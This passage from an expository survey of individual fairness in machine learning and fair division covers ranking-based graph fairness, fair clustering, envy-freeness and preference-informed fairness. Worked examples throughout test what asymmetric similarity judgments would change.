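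The causal model is another source of doubt. Alvarez and Ruggieri knew the correct model for the loan data because they had written it. For real data, they would ask the people involved to agree on a model, but they accept that several models may fit the same data and give different results. They also admit that looking for indirect discrimination in data already known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy.

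### Ranked lists on graphs

Some fairness researchers work with graphs, in which each node is a person or item and each link is a connection such as a friendship or purchase. A graph neural network predicts something about each node from its own features and those of the nodes around it. *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness for such networks by ranking. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) gives two reasons for abandoning the usual limit on gaps in outcomes: the same distance can mean different things for different people, and nobody knows how large a gap a given distance should allow.

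The REDRESS method ranks everybody else in two lists for each person. The first ranks them by how similar they are to that person before the model makes its predictions, and the second by how similar their predictions are to that person's. The model is fair if the two lists match for everyone. In practice, REDRESS scores the agreement near the top of each pair of lists and averages the scores.

Two people can have different places on each other's lists even when the underlying similarity is symmetric. Ben is first on Ana's list, for example, but she is second on his. If the chances of a loan are 0.2 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.6 for Chloe, each person's list ranks the other two in the same order as the closeness of their chances. If the bank lowers Ben's chance to 0.3, his list no longer matches, because his chance is now closer to Ana's than to Chloe's. The other two lists still match, so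 only Ben has a complaint.

Ranking avoids the need to choose a scale, but it sets no limit on how far apart people's chances may be. Chances of 0, 0.6 and 0.9 satisfy the definition, and so do chances of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, which put the three people in the opposite order. The comparison starts from a particular person but does not indicate whether that person is better or worse off than the others.

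Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, address a practical problem that these methods share, which is that they need to know the similarity of every pair. FairExpand starts with a few known pairs and alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains the network to classify nodes accurately while keeping the total

Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ ‖ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ‖²

small, where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of i and j, and ŷᵢ is the list of numbers that the network produces for i. In the second, it predicts which other pairs are similar, adds the most likely ones and a few random ones, and starts again.

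FairExpand's similarity information is symmetric. Salganik and colleagues simulate it with the cosine similarity between nodes' features, which is the same in both directions, and they use the symmetry of S in one of their derivations. If S were asymmetric, the penalty would be the same as if the two directions were averaged. Suppose S(Ana, Ben) is 0.9 and S(Ben, Ana) is 0.3. Both multiply the same squared gap, so their combined weight is 1.2, the same as if both were 0.6. The two-sided constraint instead enforces the stricter of the two judgments.

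The evidence for FairExpand concerns missing information, not direction. On a network of 18,333 researchers with only 50 known pairs, it reduced the total above from about 32,600 to 2,800, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The first step alone reduced the total to 8,000, with an F1 score of 0.88. Salganik and colleagues combine fairness and accuracy in a single score, and FairExpand scored best on five of six networks and second best on the other. REDRESS did poorly under these conditions, with an F1 score of 0.32 on the researcher network. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on relative order, which a handful of known pairs can't establish.

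### Counting gaps in one direction

*B-Fair* makes the comparison mutual and then offers a choice about the gap. To save computation, it first lists each person's nearest neighbours. These lists may not be mutual, so it keeps a pair if either person is on the other's list. On the line, it keeps the pairs Ana and Ben, and Ben and Chloe. Keeping only mutual pairs would have dropped Ana from the audit.

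Each pair has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger for people with more similar relevant features. The method also estimates πᵢ, the probability that somebody at i's location belongs to a minority. For outcomes O between 0 and 1 and a tolerance η, the part of a gap that counts is

Vᵢⱼ = max(0, |Oᵢ − Oⱼ| − η).

The symmetric statistic averages these gaps over all pairs, giving more weight to pairs from areas that differ more in their minority population:

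T_sym = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Vᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ.

The directional statistic adds a factor δᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the person in the area with the higher π has the worse outcome, and 0 otherwise:

T_dir = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Vᵢⱼ δᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ.

Suppose two pairs have equal weight, each with a difference of 0.2 in π and a V of 0.1. If the person in the area with more minority residents does worse in both pairs, T_sym and T_dir are both 0.02. If that person does worse in one pair and better in the other, T_sym is still 0.02 but T_dir falls to 0.01. *B-Fair* recommends the symmetric version for detecting any unfairness linked to location, and the directional one for investigating discrimination against minority areas. The direction here depends on where people live, whereas in the one-sided constraint it depends on which of two people is behind.

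*B-Fair* analyzes car insurance prices in Chicago that ProPublica and *Consumer Reports* collected, although its abstract mentions data on reoffending. Each record is one insurer's price in one ZIP code for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a clean driving record. The only relevant feature is the cost of past claims per insured car. ProPublica and *Consumer Reports* found that 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois charged at least 10% more in ZIP codes with a non-white majority than in white ones with similar risk.

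The directional statistic was 0.0037, just below the threshold of 0.00372 that *B-Fair* obtained by shuffling the data. The p-value was 0.068, so the result was inconclusive. *B-Fair* recalculated the statistic 500 times, using different plausible versions of the minority map and the risk feature. The average was 0.004, with a 95% interval from 0.0039 to 0.0041, and all 500 values were above the threshold. *B-Fair* treats this as decisive evidence of unfairness and estimates the price gap at about $59, compared with $32 from the single best map.

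The second result is weaker than it looks. Random error in π tends to widen the differences between areas, and because the statistic counts only differences in one direction, errors that reduce it do not fully offset errors that increase it. Using many uncertain maps would therefore raise the average even if prices had nothing to do with minority residents. The comparison is fair only if the threshold allows for the same error, yet *B-Fair* uses 0.00372 in both tests. The error could matter a good deal here, because the estimated π ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73 across the city.

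*B-Fair* does not report the symmetric statistic, T_sym, for these data. Subtracting T_dir from T_sym would have shown how much of the price variation favoured the areas with more minority residents.

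## Clustering in which each person names who is similar to them

In Chakrabarti and colleagues' model of fair clustering, the similarity sets come from the people themselves, unlike nearest-neighbour lists. A person j feels fairly treated if the people in j's set, S_j, don't get much better service than j does.

Clustering divides people into groups, often by choosing a central point for each group. In the k-center problem, a planner chooses the locations of at most k people as centres, assigns each person j to a centre φ(j), and tries to minimize the largest distance d(j, φ(j)) between a person and their centre. The centres might be clinics, with distance measuring travel, or typical profiles that a company uses to decide what to show its customers. A customer far from their assigned profile gets a poor match.

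Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Eva live along a straight road, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 km, and the planner can open two clinics. Clinics at Ben's and Dan's homes solve the ordinary problem. Ana, Chloe and Eva travel 1 km each, and Ben and Dan don't travel.

### Two versions of the constraint

The stricter version compares j with the best-served person in j's set:

d(j, φ(j)) ≤ α · min { d(j′, φ(j′)) : j′ in S_j }.

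The weaker version replaces the minimum with the average over S_j. The factor α is at least 1, and α = 1 would mean that nobody is served worse than the people they compare themselves with.

Suppose Ana names Ben and Chloe, while Ben names only Chloe. With clinics at Ben's and Dan's homes, Ana travels 1 km, Ben 0 km and Chloe 1 km. The shortest distance in Ana's set is 0 km, so the stricter constraint fails for every α. The average is 0.5 km, so the weaker constraint holds if α is at least 2. If Ben's clinic moves to Ana's home, Ana travels 0 km and Ben travels 1 km, but Ben has no complaint because he compares himself only with Chloe, who also travels 1 km. Of the two, only Ana can object to the other's shorter trip.

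The stricter constraint is a one-sided constraint in disguise. If nobody's distance is zero, let M(j) be minus the logarithm of j's distance to their centre, so that a higher M means better service. The rule then becomes M(j′) − M(j) ≤ ln α for everybody j names, and it sets no limit for anybody else. In other words, the asymmetric distance from j to j′ is ln α if j names j′ and infinite if not. As before, limits add up along a chain. If Ana names Ben and Ben names Chloe, Ana can travel at most α² times as far as Chloe, even if Ana has never heard of her. (The comparison concerns how far people travel, not whether Ana would rather use Ben's clinic, which is the question that envy-freeness asks.)

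### Why the factor is 2

Perfect equality is often impossible. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that for every α below 2, there are cases that no choice of centres and assignments can satisfy. If the five people on the road all name one another, they are such a case under the stricter constraint, because whichever two homes the planner chooses and however she assigns people, somebody travels at least twice as far as somebody else.

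A solution always exists when α is at least 2 and the planner may open at least two centres. She can find the two people who live farthest apart, at a distance D, open a centre at each of their homes, and send everybody to the *farther* of the two. Everybody then travels at most D, and at least D/2 because a person's distances to the two centres add up to at least D. So nobody travels more than twice as far as anybody else, and the constraint holds whatever sets people have named.

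This proof also shows a flaw in the constraint. The constraint limits inequality, so the planner can satisfy it by making the lucky people worse off. In the road example, she could leave the clinics at Ben's and Dan's homes but send each man to the other's clinic. The distances become 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 km, which satisfies α = 2. Ben and Dan each walk 2 km farther, and Ana, Chloe and Eva gain nothing.

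### What it costs

The price of fairness is the cost of the best fair solution divided by the cost of the best unrestricted one. In this model, it has no upper limit. *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024), a critique that two of the model's designers helped write, shows how this happens with an example of five people on a line. Two neighbours live at one end, two at the other, and the fifth person lives in the middle. The neighbours in each pair name each other, and the fifth person names nobody else.

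If the five people live at 0, 0.1, 10, 19.9 and 20 km and three clinics are allowed, the ordinary solution gives each neighbourhood one clinic, and nobody travels more than 0.1 km. The stricter constraint rules this out because, in each pair, the neighbour with a clinic at home travels 0 km and the other can't. A pair can use local clinics only if both members have one, so serving both pairs locally would take four clinics. At least one pair must therefore go elsewhere, and the longest trip is at least 10 km. The price of fairness is 100, and it grows without limit as the neighbours move closer together.

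The fair solution that Dickerson and colleagues describe sends everybody to the middle, which makes four people much worse off and nobody better off. The planner could satisfy the constraint with somewhat less harm by giving the first two neighbours a clinic each and putting the third clinic in the middle. The longest trip would still be 10 km, but two people wouldn't have to travel at all. The k-center objective rates the two solutions equally because it counts only the longest trip.

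The critique also gives a case where the comparison hides outliers. Data analysts often treat a point far from its centre as an outlier, but a fair solution can assign two groups to each other's centres, as with Ben and Dan. Everybody is then far from their centre, so a real outlier no longer stands out.

For α of at least 2, Chakrabarti and colleagues give efficient algorithms that guarantee a longest distance of at most 5 · max(R*, R_m), where R* is the smallest longest distance that any fair solution can achieve and R_m is the largest radius within which anybody may name others. In the example with three clinics, R* is 10 km and R_m can be as small as 0.1 km, so the worst-case bound is 50 km, which has no practical value on a road only 20 km long. A single person with a large radius can also raise R_m and weaken the guarantee for everybody.

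Another variant lets the planner open up to 2k centres. Extra centres help because equal treatment is hardest for people who live near a centre but not at it. In the five-person example, raising the limit from three clinics to six gives everybody a clinic at home. In certain cases the algorithms also keep the price of fairness bounded. However, a planner with a fixed budget may not be able to double the number of clinics.

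The experiments use five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used in machine-learning research. Chakrabarti and colleagues built the similarity sets by drawing a random radius for each person, without asking anyone who seemed similar to them. A real survey might produce sets that look nothing like circles with random radii. Dickerson and colleagues later criticized papers on fair clustering for relying on UCI data with little discussion of whether clustering suits the data. The model lets the planner refuse a set that somebody submits, to guard against misreporting.

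### Asymmetric names and asymmetric distances

The model allows less asymmetry than the phrase "perceives as similar" suggests. The underlying distance is symmetric, and people may name only others who are close to them by that distance, though they can leave some of those people out.

The proof that rules out perfect equality uses pairs of people who name each other, so the remaining asymmetry isn't the obstacle. One-way names can make the problem easier. Suppose each person on the road names only those who live farther along it, so Ana names the other four and Eva names nobody. The planner opens clinics at Ben's and Chloe's homes. Ana and Chloe go to Ben's, and Ben, Dan and Eva go to Chloe's. From Ana to Eva, the distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 km, so nobody travels farther than anybody they name. This satisfies α = 1, which was impossible when everyone named everyone else.

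An asymmetric distance is much more damaging. Imagine three villages, A, B and C, in order down a fast river. Any trip downstream takes 1 hour and any trip upstream takes 10. These times obey the triangle inequality, so they form a quasi-metric. Everybody names everybody, and the planner can open two clinics. A's people never travel for more than an hour, wherever the clinics are. C's people either have a clinic at home or travel upstream for 10 hours. If anyone uses a clinic at home, their travel time is zero, and people in the village without a clinic can't match it. If nobody does, C's trip takes ten times as long as A's. So no solution exists for any α below 10, and a faster river would make the factor larger. The proof of the guarantee at α = 2 adds the distance from one centre to a person and the distance from that person to the other centre. The guarantee fails here because the first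 distance equals the person's trip to that centre only when distances are symmetric.

Even without a fairness constraint, k-center is harder when distances are asymmetric. Simple algorithms for the symmetric problem always get within a factor of 2 of the best solution. Chuzhoy, Guha and colleagues (2005) show in *Asymmetric k-Center is log∗ n-Hard to Approximate* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant factor for the asymmetric problem. The unavoidable factor grows like log* n, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to n to bring it to 1 or below. With base-2 logarithms, this number is only 5 for the world's population, so the obstacle is more theoretical than practical.

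### A radius from local density

An older approach gives each person an individual guarantee without asking for their opinion. In *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019) consider where to build k hospitals in a county with both cities and farmland. A person in the city might reasonably expect a hospital within a mile, but a farmer would not. If n people share k hospitals, each hospital serves n/k people on average. A person's "neighbourhood radius" is therefore the radius of the smallest circle around their home that contains at least n/k people, including them. A solution is α-fair if everyone has a hospital within α times their neighbourhood radius.

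With five people on the road and two clinics, each person's radius must contain three people. The radius is 2 km for Ana and Eva, who live at the ends, and 1 km for the other three. Clinics at Ben's and Dan's homes put a clinic within everyone's radius, although they violated the stricter similarity-set constraint. Ana's guarantee is weaker because of where she lives on the road, not because of anything she believes about herself. She also has no claim based on how well Ben is served.

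A factor of 2 is always achievable here too, but the method doesn't make anybody travel farther than necessary:

1. Open a centre at the home of the remaining candidate with the smallest radius.
2. Remove every candidate whose distance from the new centre is at most the sum of their own radius and that of the person who lives there.
3. Repeat until no candidates remain.

The circles around the chosen centres never overlap, and each contains at least n/k people, so there can be at most k centres. Anybody removed in the second step has a radius at least as large as the centre's, so the centre is within twice that person's radius. Jung and colleagues also show that in some cases no factor below 2 is possible, and that finding the best factor for a given population is NP-hard. A refined version of this method achieved better factors than standard clustering algorithms on address data from two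 American counties.

In *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering*, Mahabadi and Vakilian (2020) justify the radius as the distance within which a person could expect to find a centre if the planner chose k people at random. They apply it to k-median, which minimizes total distance, and k-means, which minimizes total squared distance. For k-center, which minimizes the longest distance, *A Subquadratic Time Approximation Algorithm for Individually Fair K-Center* gives a method that keeps everybody within twice their radius and the longest distance within twice the optimum.

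The radius could also come from the person. In *Individually Fair Facility Location*, Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026) allow any radius for each person. The planner can open any number of facilities, each with an opening cost, and minimizes the total of opening and travel costs. Their algorithm finds a solution that costs at most 1.725 times as much as the cheapest one that respects every radius, and it serves everybody within three times their own radius.

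The factor of 3 comes from a detour with three legs. The algorithm gives each person a set of possible facilities within their radius and picks representatives whose sets don't overlap, starting with those whose facilities are closest. It then opens one facility from each representative's set. Everyone else shares a facility with some representative, so they can go to the shared facility, then to the representative, then to the representative's open facility. No leg is longer than the person's own radius. The middle leg runs from a facility to a person, the reverse of a normal trip, so this argument also needs a symmetric distance.

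Dabas and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee a factor smaller than 3 while keeping the clustering objective within a constant multiple of the optimum. This refutes a claim by Liu, Xu and Zhang, also from 2026, that an efficient algorithm could respect every radius exactly with an objective at most twice the optimum. The worst case seems rare. In tests on real data, Dabas and colleagues' algorithm served over 99.8% of people within their stated radius and nobody beyond 1.5 times it. A method designed for equal radii exceeded the limit for about a fifth of people when the radii varied, in one case by a factor of 216.

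If people could state their own radii, the planner would have to accommodate every demanding one. When a person asks for a clinic within 1 km, the planner can satisfy them only by bringing a clinic closer. If the person instead names a similarity set, the planner can also answer their complaint by moving the clinic of someone in that set farther away.

### Similar people in the same cluster

Kar, Medya and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Based Individual Fairness in k-Clustering*, object that the radius no longer captures the original idea of treating similar people similarly, because the people who live near Ana need not resemble her in any other way. They count two people as similar if at least a given fraction of their features match, and require each person v to share a cluster with at least m_v similar people. Similarity is therefore mutual, but the quota can differ from person to person,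 so Ana may need three similar people in her cluster while Ben needs none. Even deciding whether any fair clustering has a lower objective value than putting everybody in one cluster is NP-complete. In experiments, their algorithm met the quota for more than 85% of people.

*Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering* (2020) stays closer to Dwork and colleagues' definition. The planner assigns each person to a centre at random, and similar people must have similar chances of getting each centre. For k-center, an efficient algorithm keeps the longest distance to at most four times the smallest possible. The method accepts any measure of similarity, so a planner could in principle use people's own judgments.

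When a teacher clusters a class into project groups, a student may care about both the group's topic and its other members. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, use one distance for the topics and another for the students, because two close friends may like different topics. Each student's loss is the distance to the topic plus the distance to the farthest member of the group. Both distances are symmetric, so the model can't represent a student who feels closer to a classmate than the classmate feels in return.

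Cookson and colleagues use the core as their fairness condition. With n people and k clusters, any group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve its own cluster. A clustering is in the core if no such group could leave to form its own cluster and make every member better off. They show that, with two symmetric distances, there is always a clustering in which no such group could cut every member's loss by more than a factor of 3 by leaving.

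No such guarantee is possible if preferences can be one-sided. Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, give an example with four people and two clusters. Ana most wants to be with Ben, Ben with Chloe, and Chloe with Ana. Each would accept either of the other two as a partner, but none of them can bear to be in a group of three or with Dan. Suppose the planner puts Ana with Dan, and Ben with Chloe. Chloe then prefers to leave with Ana, who is glad to get away from Dan. The same happens if Ben or Chloe is put with Dan, because whoever most wants to be with that person will leave their current partner. In every possible clustering, some pair would rather leave and form their own group, and both would improve their position by an infinite factor.

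The problem arises here because the dislike is not equal in both directions. If the two people in each pair among the three disliked being together equally, the planner could put the best-matched pair together and leave the third person with Dan. The third person would want to leave, but neither member of the pair would gain by going with them.

Caragiannis and colleagues restore a guarantee by making it harder to object. Under "fully justified representation", a group has a valid objection only if leaving would make every member better off than the group's best-off member is now. When Ana is with Dan and Chloe is with Ben, Ana and Chloe want to leave together, and Chloe is currently the better off of the two. Leaving would give Ana only her second choice, which is no better than what Chloe already has with Ben, so the objection fails. A clustering that satisfies this weaker condition always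 exists, however one-sided people's preferences are, but the algorithm that finds it can be very slow.

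## Fairness judged from each person's own position

The core concerns groups whose members would all do better by leaving. Envy-freeness, a condition that the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian developed in the 1960s and 1970s, concerns one pair of people at a time. It requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own. If M(x) stands for x's outcome, or for x's chances of the various outcomes, then for every x and y,

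M(x) ≽ₓ M(y),

where ≽ₓ means that x likes the first at least as much as the second.

The subscript makes the condition directional. Suppose a company sends Ana to its Paris office and Ben to its Leeds office, and both would rather live in Paris. Ben envies Ana, but she doesn't envy him. If Ben instead preferred Leeds, neither would envy the other, and swapping their postings would make each envy the other. The gap in the two-sided constraint, by contrast, is the same whichever person comes first.

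Envy-freeness needs no distance, so no regulator has to decide how alike two people are. The price is that it ignores qualifications. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, give the example of a university that assigns computer science students to interviews at a career fair. Ana, Ben and Chloe have similar grades but rank the employers X, Y and Z differently:

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
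|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

If each gets their first choice, nobody envies anybody. Another person, Dan, ranks the employers as Ana does but has much lower grades. If Ana gets the interview with X and Dan gets no interview, he envies her, so the allocation is not envy-free. When many people have the same first choice, a university that gives it to one of them must give it to all of them to prevent envy, even if some have done little to earn it.

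Individual fairness works in Dan's case because his distance from Ana is large, but it fails for the other three. They are close to one another, so they must have similar chances of each interview, and the university can't give each of them the one they want. The condition does prevent envy between people at distance zero, because it requires them to have identical chances. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) gives a version of this result for people in the same relevant category.

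Another way to relax envy-freeness is to disregard some kinds of envy. In *Rawlsian equity* (2026), whether Dan's envy of Ana counts as justified depends on how each of them ranks the interview she received. This test uses only preferences, so it wouldn't help a university that wanted to consider grades.

### Preference-informed individual fairness

Kim and colleagues combine the two conditions. When x compares their outcome with y's, there must be some alternative outcome p(x; y) that x could have received and that satisfies two requirements:

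D(p(x; y), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

M(x) ≽ₓ p(x; y).

There must be an alternative outcome for x that is close enough to y's outcome to satisfy ordinary individual fairness, and x must like their actual outcome at least as much as this alternative. So the university may treat Ana very differently from Ben if she likes her treatment at least as much as some treatment close to his.

Giving Ana, Ben and Chloe their first choices now counts as fair. When Ana and Ben compare themselves with each other, the alternative can be the other person's interview, because Ana prefers her own, X, and Ben prefers his, Y. Dan has no complaint either if his distance from Ana is 1, because the alternative can then be anything, including no interview, which is what he got.

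Kim and colleagues stress that p(x; y) and p(y; x) are generally different, which matters a great deal when the distance is asymmetric. Under the two-sided constraint, the smaller of the two distances always sets the limit. But here the two comparisons involve different alternatives and different people's preferences, and d(Ana, Ben) appears only in the comparison that protects Ana.

Individual fairness and envy-freeness are both special cases of this definition. It becomes individual fairness if the alternative must always be x's actual outcome, and envy-freeness if it must always be y's. Any policy that satisfies either of these older conditions therefore satisfies the new one too.

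### How much people gain

Kim and colleagues measure the benefit by social welfare, the sum of everybody's utility. Suppose 100 equally qualified students each want an interview with one of ten employers, and ten students want each employer. A student gets a utility of 1 from the right interview and 0 from any other. If all the distances are zero, individual fairness requires the same lottery for everyone, and total welfare is 10 whichever lottery the university chooses. Under the new definition, everybody can have the interview they want, for a total of 100.

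In general, the ratio between the two totals can be as large as the number of outcomes. If people can have arbitrary preferences over lotteries, it can be as large as the number of people. These worst cases depend on the distance between every two people being zero, which makes individual fairness as restrictive as possible.

A second result avoids this weakness. On an advertising platform, each advertisement may have its own distance, because two users can be alike as candidates for a job and different as buyers of toys. Kim and colleagues set the distance for each advertisement to the difference in how much the two users value it, so similarity and benefit agree perfectly. Suppose everybody values a general advertisement at 1, while 1% of users value a specialized one at 100 and the rest value it at 0. Showing each user their favourite gives an average welfare of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 =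 1.99. Under individual fairness, everybody must see the general advertisement with the same probability, so showing the specialized one more often to the 1% means showing the general one less often to everybody. The best possible average is then 1. With more advertisements, the ratio between the two averages can again approach the number of outcomes.

The definition permits these gains but doesn't guarantee them. In another example from Kim and colleagues, everybody wants outcome P and gets nothing from Q or R. The decision-maker earns slightly more than 0.5 from each person who gets P, but earns 1 by giving Q to half of the population and R to the other half. If all distances are zero, individual fairness leads the decision-maker to give everybody P. The preference-informed version leads to the split between Q and R, which it allows because nobody prefers another person's outcome to their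 own. They suggest adding a minimum level of welfare, or requiring that each person do at least as well as under some benchmark that satisfies individual fairness.

### Finding the best policy

Kim and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can find the best policy efficiently if the objective is convex, which covers every linear loss, and D is the total variation distance. People's preferences must also take one of two forms. They may rank lotteries by expected utility, or they may prefer one lottery to another only if, for every level of utility, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level. In both cases, the requirements become linear inequalities. The alternatives p(x; y) enter as extra variables, one set for each ordered pair of people, so the problem can still be large. With 1,000 people and ten outcomes, they add almost ten million variables.

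As with the one-sided constraint, an asymmetric distance would not make this problem harder. More complicated preferences, such as wanting a varied set of advertisements, would cause difficulty, and Kim and colleagues leave that case open.

The method also requires the decision-maker to know what people want. If a platform estimates preferences from past behaviour, it may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately than the majority's, and the policy would then satisfy the definition for the estimated preferences but not for people's actual ones.

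### When everybody wants the same outcome

For a loan that every applicant wants, the definition simplifies. Let M(x) be x's chance of a loan. The alternative p(x; y) must lie within d(x, y) of M(y), and M(x) must be at least as high as the alternative. The easiest alternative to match is the lowest one allowed, M(y) − d(x, y), or zero if that is negative. So a suitable alternative exists exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y) − d(x, y), which means

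M(y) − M(x) ≤ d(x, y).

This is the one-sided constraint, so an asymmetric distance still has an effect. The regulator's distances from the start were d(Ana, Ben) = 0.05 and d(Ben, Ana) = 0.20. If Ben's chance is 0.60, Ana's alternative must be between 0.55 and 0.65, and she has no complaint as long as her chance is at least 0.55. If instead Ana's chance is 0.60, Ben's alternative may be as low as 0.40.

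Kim and colleagues come close to this result without stating it. They define a related condition called metric envy-freeness, in which uₓ is x's utility:

uₓ(M(x)) ≥ uₓ(M(y)) − d(x, y).

In other words, x may envy y by at most the distance between them. *Preference-Informed Fairness* proves that this condition is equivalent to its main definition, up to a constant factor, if utility changes neither much faster nor much slower than the outcome itself, and mentions two-outcome decisions as a natural case. If a loan is worth 1 to everybody and a refusal 0, the factor is 1 and both definitions become the inequality above. But the paper always takes d to be a single metric shared by everyone, and one of its proofs uses d(x, y) and d(y, x) interchangeably. When the distance is symmetric and everyone wants the same outcome, the one-sided constraint is equivalent to the two-sided one, so the paper's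 preference-informed fairness adds nothing to individual fairness in this case.

When preferences vary more, metric envy-freeness can be too weak. Kim and colleagues consider two people at a distance of 0.5 and two outcomes. Each person values their favourite outcome at 1 and the other at 0.5. If each gets the outcome the other wants, each envies the other by exactly 0.5, which metric envy-freeness allows. Preference-informed fairness rules this out, because the only alternative a person likes no better than their worst outcome is that outcome itself, which is at a distance of 1 from what the other person got.

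Asymmetry can also lose its effect when two people want opposite things. Suppose Ana wants the night shift and Ben wants the day shift. If Ben has a higher chance of the night shift than Ana, both can complain. Ana's complaint limits the difference to d(Ana, Ben) and Ben's limits it to d(Ben, Ana), so the smaller distance is the limit, as under the two-sided constraint. If Ana has the higher chance, neither can complain and there is no limit. This seems right to me, since only differences that both of them dislike are restricted.

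Preference-informed fairness takes each person's preferences into account but uses one shared distance to measure similarity. If we replace that distance with personal ones, x's complaint depends on what x wants and on how similar x considers y to be, and the formulas need no other change.

### From distances to networks

Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, apply preference-informed fairness to the assignment of doctors to hospitals. Their definition allows a doctor to envy a colleague if changing the colleague's outcome by no more than the distance between them would remove the envy. Their main results are for distances that are always 0 or 1. These distances divide the doctors into clusters, and the definition prohibits envy within a cluster but not between clusters.

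Karni and colleagues show that the standard Gale–Shapley matching algorithm can fail to achieve even this simple version of fairness when every hospital is indifferent between similar doctors. They design algorithms that avoid this when every distance is 0 or 1. For distances in between, they prove that no algorithm in a broad class can always find a matching that is both fair and stable. A matching is stable if hospitals have no fair alternative that they would prefer.

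The clusters exist because Karni and colleagues assume a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If personal distances are 0 or 1 and neither property holds, the result is a directed network instead, with an arrow from x to y whenever d(x, y) = 0, meaning x regards y as similar. Then x must not envy anyone x's arrows point to, but may envy anyone else. Researchers in fair division had already studied this condition for other reasons.

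### Comparing oneself with neighbours

Cake cutting is the standard problem of dividing something, such as land or computing time, among people who value its parts differently. Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes (2016), in *Fair Division via Social Comparison*, add a network in which an arrow from x to y means that x can see y's piece. A division is locally envy-free if nobody prefers a piece they can see to their own. The paper bases this on research in psychology and economics suggesting that people mostly compare themselves with those they know.

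*Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2020) considers how to allocate items that can't be split. In its opening example, a company must give out all four of its rewards to a team of three: a language course, a television appearance, a better office and an employee-of-the-month award. If everybody compares themselves with everybody else, somebody will always be envious. But if the two sales managers accept that their boss deserves more and don't compare themselves with her, the company can avoid envy by giving her two rewards and each of them one.

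Bredereck and colleagues think one-way comparisons are common. Followers of a social media influencer know far more about the influencer's life than the influencer knows about theirs, and subordinates may not envy their bosses, at least up to a point. Their model doesn't include that limit. In it, a sales manager who doesn't compare himself with his boss has no complaint whether she gets two rewards or all four.

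Suppose nobody's arrows lead back to them. Ana compares herself with Ben and Chloe, Ben compares himself with Chloe, and Chloe compares herself with nobody. Since nobody compares themselves with Ana, she can have the whole cake. Ben and Chloe get nothing, but Ben compares himself only with Chloe, who also has nothing. Abebe and colleagues note that every network without cycles contains at least one person with whom nobody compares themselves, so such a division always exists. Bredereck and colleagues use the same solution for indivisible goods, and a computer can find it in linear time.

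This division satisfies everybody's own standard yet leaves two of the three people with nothing, which is the most serious warning for anybody who wants to base fairness on personal comparisons. Bredereck and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like a flaw in the model. They reply that people may trust the authority that made the decision or accept the result for the greater good, and that some agents may be machines without emotions. The first two replies assume that the division is acceptable for some other reason, in which case the absence of envy does not help justify it.

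Suppose we add one arrow, so that Chloe compares herself with Ana. If all three value the cake in the same way, Ana must have at least as much as Ben, Ben at least as much as Chloe, and Chloe at least as much as Ana. Their shares must therefore be equal, even though Ben doesn't compare himself with Ana and Chloe doesn't compare herself with Ben. For indivisible goods that everyone values equally, Bredereck and colleagues show that everybody in such a loop must receive the same number, so three people in a loop can't fairly share four identical prizes. When a network contains some loops but doesn't connect everybody, finding a fair allocation can be NP-hard, even if all the prizes are identical and nobody compares themselves with more than two others.

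Finite distances would also prevent Ana from taking everything. A missing arrow means there is no limit on how far one person's chance of a loan can exceed the other's. If Ben doesn't consider himself similar to Ana but still puts her at a distance of 0.20, her chance can exceed his by at most 0.20. A list of the people somebody regards as similar is easier to collect than a distance to every other person, but it doesn't limit how far anyone left off the list can get ahead of them.

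Some recent models avoid the problem by making comparisons mutual. In *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations* (2026), either of two linked people can envy the other, and the goal is to minimize total envy over all links. Each person gets exactly one house, so nobody could take everything even if the links were directed.

### The use and the cost of mutual comparison

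Abebe and colleagues show how one person with mutual links can make a division easier. Suppose Eva and each of the others can see each other's pieces, and the links among the others are one-way and form no cycles. Eva cuts the cake into as many pieces as there are people, all equal in her eyes. The others then choose in an order that puts each person before everybody they compare themselves with, and Eva takes the last piece. The others don't envy Eva or any neighbour who chose later, because they could have taken those pieces themselves, and Eva envies nobody because she values all the pieces equally. With five people, this takes at most 18 questions about how they value parts of the cake. Abebe and colleagues prove that if one person cuts without knowing the others' tastes, and the others only choose among the pieces, the method isn't guaranteed to work on any more complicated network.

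Mutual comparison can, however, reduce the total value that people place on their pieces. Abebe and colleagues use this total to compare the best locally envy-free division with the best division of any kind. On any connected network with mutual links, the loss can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 people, they construct a case where the best division has a total value of 100 and the best locally envy-free one has at most 5. The bound applies even to networks with few links, where they had expected a smaller loss because there are fewer opportunities for envy.

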